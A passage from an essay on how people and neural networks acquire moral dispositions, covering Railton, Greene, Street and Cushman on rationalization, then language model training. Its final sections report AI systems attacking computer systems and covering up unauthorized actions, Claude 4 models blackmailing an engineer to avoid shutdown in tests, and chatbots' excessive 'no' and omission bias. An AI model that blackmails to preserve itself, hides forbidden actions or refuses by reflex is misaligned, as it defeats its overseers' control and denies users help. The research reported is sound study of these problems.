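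Greene finds this explanation very plausible but thinks the case is unusual. Gay people are born into every kind of family, including hostile ones, but white parents with strong racial prejudices don't unexpectedly find that their child is Black. Attitudes to gay people may have changed quickly because the conflict arose within families as well as between groups. Greene suspects that progress would have been much slower if gay people had been born only to accepting parents. He adds that if groups' conflicting intuitions aren't genetic, people must have learned them, so people acquire prejudice through the same learning that sometimes frees them from it.

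The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on when we can hope for a prejudice to weaken. If Railton is right, it should weaken wherever people get better evidence about its targets. If Greene is right, that evidence has to come from someone they already love, which is impossible for many other prejudices.

Social approval must also have contributed at some point. Once most people in a town accept same-sex marriage, newcomers can learn to accept it by noticing what others think. But social approval can't explain why the first people changed their minds, since their neighbors still disapproved. Researchers can't separate the two influences using only the overall rise in acceptance, but they could look at whether individuals changed their minds after learning that someone close to them was gay or after those around them had changed.

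### Prejudice from a skewed sample

Railton attributes implicit bias to learning from unrepresentative experience rather than to an inborn hostility to outsiders. Such hostility should make people favor their own group, but implicit bias tends to favor groups with higher status, and members of a stigmatized group often hold the negative stereotype of their own group. Implicit bias also isn't fully established until about age six, as children seem to need time to learn which groups their society looks up to.

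On this view, people should be able to unlearn a bias through new experiences. Railton cites research in which contact between groups reduced bias most reliably when people worked toward a common goal, needed one another's contributions and had to take one another's perspective. Such contact could change implicit bias even in people who kept expressing prejudice openly.

A skewed sample can explain some prejudices. Setman (2022), in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, describes someone whose impression of another ethnic group comes mainly from news reports about violent crime. More representative reports would correct that impression. But a representative sample of an unjust society can teach a prejudice too. Suppose 95 of a country's 100 judges are men because law schools long excluded women. A girl who sees all 100 judges will associate judges with men, even though her sample isn't skewed.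 To avoid concluding that women are unfit to be judges, she needs to know why there are so few. A learner can use that information only if it has a causal model, not just a record of which things go together.

### Blame as training

Praise and blame have appeared so far mainly as sources of conformity, but Setman argues that they also help people respond to good reasons. He starts from a puzzle about responsibility. If Judie hires a white candidate over a better-qualified Black one because of a bias she isn't aware of, it seems unfair to blame her for something she didn't choose. Blaming her instead for not learning about her bias earlier and removing the names from the applications can raise the same problem, because she may not have chosen whatever explains that failure either.

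Setman adopts an answer from Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, who hold that how well people respond to reasons depends partly on their sensitivity to those reasons and partly on their sensitivity to what others expect of them. Judie may be more careful if she knows that colleagues will ask her to justify her choice. Blaming her is fair, on this account, if people in her position can generally do better when others hold them responsible. A heart attack is an excuse because blame would not help. Setman adds that blame can train people's intuitions as well as make them stop and think.

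This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that social feedback can only corrupt. It is less effective against Greene, because the same mechanism would also operate in a firm that blamed Judie for hiring the Black candidate. Setman concedes that social interaction can train people badly and sees this as a further reason to hold one another to higher standards, but that leaves open how a community finds out which standards are higher.

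Feedback that includes reasons may help moral learning follow moral truth rather than social approval. If a colleague tells Judie "she had ten more years of experience," Judie can check that against the applications. Checking reasons in this way can expose a mistake in the group's own view, which a like or a scowl alone can't do.

### Whether the causes of a belief can undermine it

Suppose researchers could trace exactly how someone came to believe that cruelty is wrong. They might be able to explain the belief in terms of crying, scolding and sympathy, without assuming that cruelty is in fact wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this would undermine the belief.

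The best-known argument that it would be a problem if moral learning did not follow moral truth is about evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses it against *realism*, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. For a realist, Hitler was morally depraved no matter what anyone thinks, or would think after reflection. Street argues that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. People in most societies think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favors. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food.

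Street argues that people inherit simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than complete judgments such as "one ought to help those who help you." Culture and reflection then develop these tendencies. This fits the learning accounts, since natural selection could have supplied the rewards that a reinforcement learner starts with.

The realist must explain how natural selection relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had led people to those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, ancestors who grasped the truths must have had more descendants. Street considers this bad science. Parents who feel they should feed their children will have more surviving children whether or not the feeling is correct, so its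 truth adds nothing to the explanation.

A similar argument applies to moral views learned from social approval, and in some ways it is more troubling than the argument from evolution. A woman who learns that she would hold the opposite view of divorce if she had grown up in the next town has a specific reason to doubt her view, because people much like her have learned otherwise. The argument from evolution gives her no such reason to doubt that pain is bad, since nearly everyone agrees that it is.

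Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that evolution gives realists no new reason to worry, whether or not it is roughly true that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, evolution pushed people's values in roughly the right direction by making them seek pleasure and avoid pain, even though it didn't select those values for being true. If it is false, most of our values are badly mistaken, and a realist can accept that. The difficulty is that we have to rely on our evolved values to decide whether pain is bad.

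*Naturalist* realists think that facts about value are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If an act's wrongness consists partly in the suffering it causes, a child who learns from a victim's crying is learning about part of what makes the act wrong. The causal explanation of the child's belief then includes a moral fact. Learning from approval would be worth less, because approval is not what makes an act right. Street replies that naturalism escapes the dilemma only in versions that aren't really realist, in which our attitudes ultimately determine which natural facts count as facts about value.

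Street's solution is to give up realism. On the kind of *constructivist* view she describes, what people have reason to do depends on which of their value judgments would survive if they brought them all into balance with one another. This view requires no coincidence, because the standard comes from the values that evolution and learning have given them. People can still be mistaken at a given moment. The boy in the slave-owning household is wrong to enjoy hitting the slave child if, on reflection, he would give more weight to his dislike of the crying than to the adults' laughter.

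But if his values were entirely cruel and fitted together perfectly, on this view he would have no reason to stop. A realist can say that he would still be wrong, but must explain how anyone raised as he was could find that out.

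## Whether rationalization turns learned values into sound beliefs

People who want to bring their values into balance first have to put them into words, and a value learned by habit doesn't come with a reason. Haidt thought the reasons people then give mostly defend a verdict they have already reached. He compared a person reasoning about morality to a lawyer defending a client, rather than a judge or scientist looking for the truth. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) agrees that people often make up their reasons afterwards, but argues that doing so can improve their thinking.

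Rationalization, as Cushman defines it, reverses the order of rational action. A man acting rationally may decide to shoot because he believes someone is about to kill him and he wants to live. A man who rationalizes shoots first and then concludes that the other person must have been a threat. He often comes to believe this himself, so he isn't just making excuses to others.

Rationalization can produce sensible beliefs because people often act on instincts, habits and social norms, which evolution, rewards and culture have shaped to work fairly well. It would be self-deception if every act came either from good reasoning or from a mistake. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that some snakes are venomous, and then says she recoiled because she believed snakes were dangerous. Her explanation is false, because she had no such belief at the time. But the belief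 is sensible, and it lets her do things that the instinct doesn't, such as warning a child. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" for this reason.

His example of a norm comes from Fiji, where pregnant and nursing women avoid certain kinds of seafood, most of them toxic. A woman who followed the custom without knowing why could infer that the food is harmful, and then keep it from her baby and from sick people too. The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that most of the mothers in the original study already believed the food was risky. The mothers may have acquired that belief by rationalizing the custom, but the study doesn't establish this.

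Habits are harder to fit into the theory, because a person who formed a habit also had the experiences behind it and could have learned from them directly. Cushman replies that people forget those experiences or never pay attention to them. Someone may remember distrusting a colleague but not what he did. Habit and planning also estimate value in different ways. A chess player can't search every line of play to its end, but moves that have often led to a win gain value anyway. The player may discover a goal to plan around by asking what those moves are good for.

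### Inferring values from acts

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs in the opposite direction from ordinary reinforcement learning: an observer sees someone's acts and works out which rewards would explain them. Programmers use this to let a machine predict or copy what people do without being told their goals. The simulated child in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues made a similar inference when it worked backward from adults' choices to how much they valued other people. Cushman thinks people who rationalize do roughly the same with their own acts, though perhaps by much simpler means. In its Bayesian form, the inference is

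probability of the values, given the act ∝ probability of the act, given the values × prior probability of the values

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The same formula works for beliefs. The prior probability is needed because any act fits many explanations. Recoiling from a snake would also make sense if snakes shot crossbows, but nobody considers that likely to begin with.

People can adopt the values they infer from behavior. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how someone who works out what another person is pursuing may start to pursue it too. In Cushman's theory, people can also infer a new desire from their own behavior and then adopt it.

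Rationalization differs from ordinary self-knowledge. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people learn their own attitudes by watching what they do, much as an outside observer would. Someone seeking self-knowledge wants to know what moved her to act, whereas someone who rationalizes, according to Cushman, is asking what facts would have made the action worth doing. The rationalizer can answer her question correctly and still be wrong about what moved her. People make the same kind of mistake about others. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out that they tend to explain one another's behavior as the result of planning, although much of it comes from habit, reflex or instinct.

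### A promise kept out of habit

Suppose Leah has promised to help an acquaintance move house. A friend offers her a concert ticket for the same day, and she refuses to break her promise, though she can't say why. Before this, she thought there was a 0.2 probability that promises matter in themselves, and not only because breaking them has bad effects. She estimates that she would refuse with a probability of 0.9 if they do matter in themselves, and 0.3 if they don't. After her refusal, the probability that they do is

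(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

If Leah's parents trained her so thoroughly that she would have refused whether or not promises matter in themselves, the two probabilities are equal and the result stays at 0.2. Her refusal is then evidence about her parents, but not about promises. If the habit is only somewhat more likely when promises do matter in themselves, say 0.9 versus 0.6, the result is 0.27. The inference is therefore useful only to the extent that whatever formed the habit was sensitive to whether promises matter in themselves.

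Breaking a promise gains a negative cached value when friends get angry or parents scold, and they probably react this way whether or not promises matter in themselves. Leah's habit of keeping promises is good evidence that breaking them usually turns out badly. If she concludes that she has a duty to keep them regardless of the results, she may be making the same mistake as the first of Greene's three rats, who took the effect of his training for a duty.

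Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka warn that people may also count the same habit as evidence more than once. Leah still has her habit after she finds a reason for it. If she treats each further refusal as new evidence, her confidence rises from 0.43 to 0.69 after the second refusal, 0.87 after the third and 0.98 after the fifth, though she has learned nothing new. To avoid this, she has to recognize that all her refusals came from one habit, which is difficult if she believes she refused for a reason each time.

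### Greene's charge of confabulation

Philosophers have developed theories about why people should keep promises and respect rights. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2007) argued that deontological philosophy is largely "an exercise in moral rationalization."

Greene's argument relies on evidence that people *confabulate*, or sincerely give false explanations of their own behavior. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the right, but they gave other reasons for their choice. People also have strong feelings that certain acts are simply forbidden. *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* quotes Greene's claim that we should expect creatures who have such feelings, and who tend to rationalize them, to produce deontology. For example, horror at pushing a man off a bridge might become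 the theory that he has a right not to be pushed, however many lives are at stake. Greene thinks consequentialism is more likely to involve genuine reasoning, but he calls his argument speculative.

If Greene is right, philosophers developed deontological principles to match people's intuitions, so the match is hardly evidence for the principles. A more ingenious philosopher may find a principle that matches the intuitions better, but the closer match wouldn't make the principle more likely to be true.

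Cushman could accept most of this account of where such principles come from. But a principle made up to fit a feeling can still be correct, just as the woman was right about snakes. To show that deontology is mistaken, Greene also has to show that the feelings behind it respond to something morally irrelevant, and he has a better case for this with muscular force than with intention.

According to *Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann, 2018), the central claim of Greene's argument is that deontological judgments come from certain emotions and not from reason. The contrast with consequentialism has become less sharp since 2007. Many people give the consequentialist answer immediately, and Greene now describes the weighing of lives as affective.

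People can also rationalize with consequentialist principles. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann describe a 2009 study in which the race of the person to be sacrificed influenced whether participants endorsed consequentialist or deontological principles. Participants then applied the principle they had endorsed to a second dilemma, in which the victim was of a different race. This supports Cushman's claim that made-up reasons can guide later judgments. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that they improve those judgments, since racial bias had influenced which principle participants endorsed.

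Some of the reasons people give describe what their judgments respond to. In interviews by Dahl and colleagues, 81 percent of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others. Nearly half of them explained that he had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers changed the story so that the man had tried to kill the five, only 27 percent said that pushing him would be wrong. So the man's involvement does affect people's judgments, as the participants had said. They may have reasoned from a principle about innocent people, or they may have had a feeling that was sensitive to innocence and described it correctly. If they had such a feeling, they did what Cushman thinks rationalization is for, which is to put into words something their intuition already took into account.

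### Reasons that suit the person who gives them

Many of the commentaries published with Cushman's article objected that he had left out the most familiar kind of rationalization. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel imagine a woman, Dana, whose newspaper seller accidentally gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool and that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, so keeping the money is fair. She would have thought it plainly wrong for anyone else to keep it. Her rationalization comes before the act and may allow her to go through with it.

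Ellis and Schwitzgebel also worry that rationalization can keep an argument from ever reaching a person's real reasons. If a friend convinces Dana that the damp newspaper is irrelevant, she will probably find another excuse, because her real reason is that she wants the money.

Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that rationalization mainly protects a person's reputation. They cite evidence that people rationalize less when they act in private. They also cite a study in which having to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. In both places, choices moved toward what the local culture approves of. If moral reasons work the same way, putting an intuition into words could make it conform more closely to the views of the person's group.

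The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks people rationalize to preserve their self-esteem and so stay motivated. In one study he cites, people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined than people who had eaten cashews to believe that cows have emotions.

Cushman replies that rationalization can be *self-serving*, when people make themselves look good and usually reason worse as a result, or *self-benefitting*, when they extract useful information from their habits, instincts and norms. He concedes that the first kind is the more typical example but argues that it doesn't rule out the second, just as a chef's knife is handy for cooking even though it makes a fistfight worse.

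A person can't easily tell which kind of rationalization she is engaged in. The beef eaters and Cushman's Fijian woman both infer, from what they do, a belief that would make it reasonable, but their practices developed differently. Eating toxic fish harms the eaters and their babies, so a community has a chance to notice the harm and change its customs. When people eat beef, the cows bear the harm, and their suffering does little to change the eaters' habits. A practice may therefore contain much better information about what harms its followers than about what harms others, which seriously limits its value as a source of moral beliefs.

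The psychologist Jesse Graham argues that groups also rationalize what they have done. His example is "manifest destiny," the idea that white Americans were meant to spread across the continent, which has been described as a rationalization of slavery and of the genocide of Native Americans. Such a belief can unite the people who hold it, and may benefit them, without being true or just.

### Whether rationalizing improves anyone's thinking

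Cushman relies partly on experiments in which people come to value something more because they chose it. In one, participants rated vacation destinations and then picked between nonsense words that supposedly contained hidden information about two of them. The researchers told each participant which destination they had "chosen," but had assigned it at random. Participants then rated that destination higher. But the psychologist Tom Stafford points out that the average change was only about 1 percent of the scale, which is weak evidence of a powerful tendency.

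Cushman answers that the participants had little to learn from a random choice between nonsense words, so a sensible person should barely change her mind. Someone who feels strongly drawn to Greece while looking through brochures could learn more by asking why. This is a fair explanation of the small effect, but it also means these experiments can't show that rationalization is useful. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle suggest a more direct test. If Cushman is right, people who get better at rationalizing their past acts should make better plans afterwards, and people prevented from doing so should make worse ones.

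The best evidence that people find good reasons for good intuitions comes from outside morality. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. De Neys reports that people who reason well often give the correct answer at once but need time to think before they can give a sound justification for it.

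In this case they can check the justification by adding up the prices, and reject it if it fails. Leah has no comparable way to check whether promises matter in themselves. The example shows that people can reason their way to a sound explanation of an intuition, but not that they usually do so on moral questions.

### Refining values or polishing them

Philosophers often put intuitions into words by a method that Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They compare their judgments about particular cases with general principles, and adjust both until the two are consistent. For example, someone who accepts the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives may find that it requires killing a patient whose organs would save several others. She can then give up the principle, restrict it, or accept that the killing is right. People who use this method give weight to their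 intuitions but can reject some of them.

Cushman regards rationalization as one form of *representational exchange*, his term for moving information between different systems in the mind. Planning that retrains habits is another. He takes up a doubt he attributes to Greene: if intuitions are only rough approximations, why should anyone who has reasoned carefully change her mind because of one?

He answers that reasoning can't supply its own goals. A woman who plans her career entirely around her income might notice that she keeps turning down well-paid jobs in other cities, and realize how much she values living near her sister. Planning more carefully for a higher income would not have shown her this. Similarly, a philosopher might learn from a persistent intuition that her principle leaves out something she cares about.

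Cushman admits, however, that by an improvement in someone's goals he means a change that makes the person biologically fitter, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether this is the kind of improvement they want. For a realist of the kind Street criticizes, it isn't, because a goal can help people survive and reproduce without being morally right. It could be more useful to a constructivist who wants to know which of her values she would still hold after reflection, but she also has no particular reason to prefer values that increase her fitness.

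Agreement between principles and judgments is also weaker evidence of their truth than it seems. Dan Simon and Keith Holyoak describe research showing that while people are still making a difficult decision, the considerations favoring the option they end up choosing start to look stronger and those favoring the alternative weaker, mostly without their awareness. A philosopher whose principles and judgments gradually come to agree may therefore be experiencing this effect rather than getting closer to the truth.

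Moral judgments can also shift factual beliefs. Stanford and colleagues report that people think a child left alone is in more danger if the parent has gone to meet a lover than to work, even though the child's circumstances are the same. If a person's view of the facts already reflects her moral judgment, she can't use it as an independent check on that judgment.

Cushman accepts that coherence alone doesn't make beliefs sound. He compares the mind to a company with one headquarters in New York and another in Los Angeles. The company could become coherent by moving both to Topeka, but it would do better to move the weaker office to the stronger one's city. People likewise need to know which of their conflicting responses to trust more. Someone who jumps at a rubber snake should conclude that her reflex misfired, not that rubber snakes are dangerous.

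She can look more closely at the snake and see that it is rubber. To check a moral intuition, she has to ask what experience it came from and whether that experience resembles the present case, as Greene asks of learned intuitions. She also has to ask whether she has any grounds for her principle apart from the intuitions it is supposed to test. If she has none, making the principle and the intuitions agree only makes her existing views more consistent.

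The participants whose principles depended on the victim's race applied the same principle to the next case. They were consistent, but they carried forward a bias presented as a principle. People who changed their minds about same-sex relationships after learning that a friend was gay also wanted to be consistent. But they had learned something about the people their old rule condemned, which gave them a reason to change the rule rather than defend it better.

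Leah could try to test her view by imagining a promise to someone who has since died, so that breaking it would upset nobody. She would probably still feel that she should keep it. But a habit would produce the same feeling, so she couldn't learn from it whether promises matter in themselves. She might learn more by talking to people who found out long afterwards that someone had broken a promise to them, and asking what they minded about it.

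## What neural network training does to moral dispositions

Researchers can train copies of an artificial neural network from the same starting point on different examples or rewards, then compare the copies' moral dispositions, meaning their tendencies to choose or recommend some acts over others. This kind of comparison isn't possible with a person, since nobody can raise her again with different parents to see whether she would still keep her promises.

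In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) extends his account of moral learning to machines. He asks how a machine could reliably detect and respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation, such as who might get hurt. He doubts that programmers could achieve this by building in principles. Philosophers still disagree about the principles, and even people who agree on one need a lot of experience to recognize a harm or to tell when a promise no longer binds. He also doubts that machines should simply adopt the preferences of the people around them, since even three- and four-year-olds resist rules they consider harmful.

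Railton suggests that machines could learn ethics much as he thinks infants do. Infants spend months predicting what the people around them will do next, and so build models of people's goals and feelings. They start out curious and willing to trust and cooperate, and experience makes their trust more selective. A machine could watch people for many hours, predicting first the next instant and later the next minute, and then learn by working alongside them. Railton doesn't think it would need feelings to model people's inner states and give their goals weight in its decisions.

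Railton hopes that ethical sensitivity learned this way would be hard to remove without damaging the machine's intelligence. He points out that people with psychopathic traits also have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes. Recent experience with capable systems gives this hope little support. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's language model Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Railton could reply that nobody trained these systems the way he recommends. In his *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, he still treated it as an open question whether the methods that had mastered games and translation could also learn to identify moral issues.

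### From predicting text to earning ratings

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn in two main stages. The first, *pretraining*, is a form of statistical learning in which the network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of human text. The text includes advice columns, court rulings and arguments about trolley cases, so a network that predicts it well has learned a lot about what people condemn and how they defend their views. But the network has to predict a villain's lines as well as a hero's, so pretraining doesn't favor good conduct over bad.

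In the second stage, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually train it first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. The network writes answers, and either people or a second network trained to imitate people's ratings rates them. An algorithm then makes highly rated answers more likely.

The simplest algorithm of this kind is called *policy gradient*. Suppose a user asks what to say to a friend with a hopeless business plan. The network has two possible answers, "be honest" and "praise the plan," and gives each with a probability of 50 percent. Raters give honesty a 1 and praise a 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Each answer has a score, and the probability of the first depends on how far its score exceeds the other's:

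probability of "be honest" = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference in scores))

The scores start out equal. The network happens to recommend honesty, which earns 0.5 more than the average. The algorithm then raises the score of that answer by

step size × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of the answer)

With a step size of 1, the increase is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other answer's score falls by the same amount, so the difference between the scores is now 0.5. This raises the probability of recommending honesty to about 62 percent and the average reward to 0.62. If the network recommends honesty again, its reward is only 0.38 above the average, and the probability rises to about 69 percent.

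The term "reward − average reward" is a prediction error. The algorithm is model-free because it receives no information about why the raters preferred one answer or what happened to the friend. If the raters had preferred flattery, the same calculation would have made flattery more likely.

Real networks calculate scores from billions of shared weights instead of storing a separate score for each answer, so training on a rating for one answer also changes the network's answers to other questions. The effect of training on moral dispositions therefore depends largely on how far these changes spread and in which direction.

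### Whether a network trained this way can plan

A network trained with a model-free algorithm can learn more than habits. "Model-free" describes how training changes the weights, and the network can use those weights to look ahead if looking ahead earned it better rewards. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, explain this for agents that have a memory. After training, rewards no longer change such an agent's weights, but activity in its memory can still adapt its behavior to new circumstances, possibly by planning. The paper mentions a 2018 proposal that the human prefrontal cortex learns to plan in a similar way. If so, model-free learning could also be the source of some human planning.

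Mao and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether an agent that helps does so for the right reason. Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves, and will put up with less inconvenience than someone who cares about the work. The researchers adapted the idea behind the devaluation test by making helping gradually more burdensome and measuring when the agent stopped.

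Their simulated world contained a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent could pick and eat any fruit but couldn't tell red from yellow. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit and couldn't reach the trees. The tall agent could help by picking and dropping a yellow fruit that the short one had tried and failed to get. To make helping a sacrifice, the researchers separated the yellow fruit from the red with a desert where nothing grew, so the tall agent lost eating time by crossing it.

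The tall agent's reward for eating was reduced whenever it was ahead of its partner:

reward = reward from fruit − β × (own recent rewards − partner's recent rewards)

If the tall agent's recent rewards came to 10 and its partner's to 4, the tall agent lost 4.5 with a β of 0.75 but only 1.5 with a β of 0.25. As the desert grew and helping became more demanding, an agent with a β of 0.75 kept helping more than one with a β of 0.5, while one with a β of 0.25 stopped immediately.

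An agent might also keep helping because it is generally inflexible. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that it gives up a morally neutral task when continuing starts to reduce its reward, and Mao and colleagues hadn't tested this. They thought it unlikely that their agents would behave differently if the short agent weren't there. The experiment is more useful for illustrating how much an agent's learned behavior depends on what counts as a reward from the start. The tall agent learned to help because the researchers had penalized it for its partner's shortfall. In Blair's account of children, the victim's distress plays a similar role.

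### A stronger preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with four language models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. In the first study, 285 Americans and the four models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. When a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, their answers usually favored doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people's. The researchers found this *omission bias* again in two further studies with 474 and 491 participants, one of which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

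Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, which people didn't do. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it instead has ruled out both options.

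Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version trained as a chatbot had the biases, but the version with only pretraining didn't. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the biases probably come from chatbot training rather than from the human text the model first learned to predict.

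Cushman's explanation of why people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions could also apply to chatbots. Raters may mark a chatbot down for recommending something harmful more often than for recommending that nobody do anything. Only acts would then gain negative values. This could explain the omission bias, but not the contradictory answers about the roommate. A chatbot with a negative value for leaving the call should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. In those cases, training seems to have made the word "no" more likely, whatever it refers to.

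### How context changes the answers

If a chatbot's answers depended only on a negative value for breaking a rule, spelling out the benefits of breaking it should make no difference. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested this with 22 language models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They used 302 difficult dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader if this is the only way to save hostages, and rewrote each in up to three ways. The rewritten versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the decision-maker's family. They put each dilemma to each model 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options.

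In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models mostly followed the rule. Most of the rewritten versions made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. A fixed aversion to rule-breaking would not shift this much, but most of the models' preference for the rule remained. Something like Crockett's sum of votes, in which outcomes are one influence among several, describes this pattern better.

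In a survey, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, and the same changes affected their answers. Making the victims family members shifted their answers by 12 points, vivid suffering by 11, and explicit benefits by 8. For the models, by contrast, explicit benefits had the largest effect on average and family ties the smallest.

The models that agreed most with people's verdicts did not always respond most like people when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 percent of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35 percent, yet OpenHermes responded to vivid suffering a little more like people did (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). With at most 20 dilemmas, that difference could be due to chance. Even if it is, a model can match people's verdicts on a fixed list of cases without responding to the same considerations.

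Julia Haas and colleagues address this problem in their 2026 *Nature* article, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. According to Sauter and Schirmer, the roadmap calls on researchers to account for the range of moral and nonmoral factors that affect moral decisions. Some nonmoral factors are trivial. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models did not hold up. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over several forms of each question, which should remove much of this effect, but they didn't test whether adding morally irrelevant details would shift the answers just as much.

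Researchers can record and change a network's internal activity in more detail than a person's. Sauter and Schirmer recorded activity in a small version of Llama 3.1 as it processed the original and rewritten dilemmas, and calculated the average difference between the two versions. Adding this difference to the network's activity made its verdicts depend more on context, and subtracting it made them depend less. The intervention lowered scores on tests of other abilities by 1 to 3 points.

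Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, observed the same network without altering it. Given 31 versions of the trolley problem, it recommended intervening in 19 and not intervening in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. About 5 percent of the active units they examined had descriptions related to ethics. They caution that units with other descriptions could also contribute to moral reasoning, so the low percentage doesn't mean ethics contributed little to the answers. Railton draws a similar conclusion about people, since their moral judgments rely heavily on the default mode network, which isn't specific to morality.

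### Training on acts and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared Claude models that they had retrained in different ways. Their employer, Anthropic, had earlier tested models in fictional dilemmas. In some of these, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so.

Kutasov and colleagues traced this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, but in the test scenarios the models acted on their own, for example by reading and sending emails. The researchers think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs, partly through science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

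To fix this, they first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, which helped surprisingly little. They then wrote new examples in which the AI behaved well and also discussed its values and obligations. Finally, they tried examples that didn't resemble the tests. In these, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

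| Further training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Good behavior with reasons, in similar scenarios | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples contained about 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the set of similar scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The broader assessment matters because training on scenarios like the test can improve the test score without much changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

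The training's effect depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases, almost as often as without the training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why good behavior makes sense. Their results fit that conclusion but don't isolate reasons as the cause. The researchers produced the best examples in the similar scenarios by instructing the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training, but the answers still reflected them. The model may therefore have learned to defer to people as much as it learned why blackmail is wrong.

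The results also provide little evidence about whether Haidt was right that people's reasons come too late to affect their judgments. A language model that writes out its reasons before it acts can use them, because each word it writes influences the next. After the advice training, for example, a model in the blackmail scenario listed five options, considered what each would involve, and accepted being shut down. But written reasoning may leave out much of what influences a decision. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

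The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Maier and colleagues had suggested that people learn when to trust moral rules partly from stories, and stories seem to influence networks too. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the effect of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Yet the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Like the child in the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a network can learn what someone values without fully adopting them.

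### Lessons that stay narrow and lessons that spread

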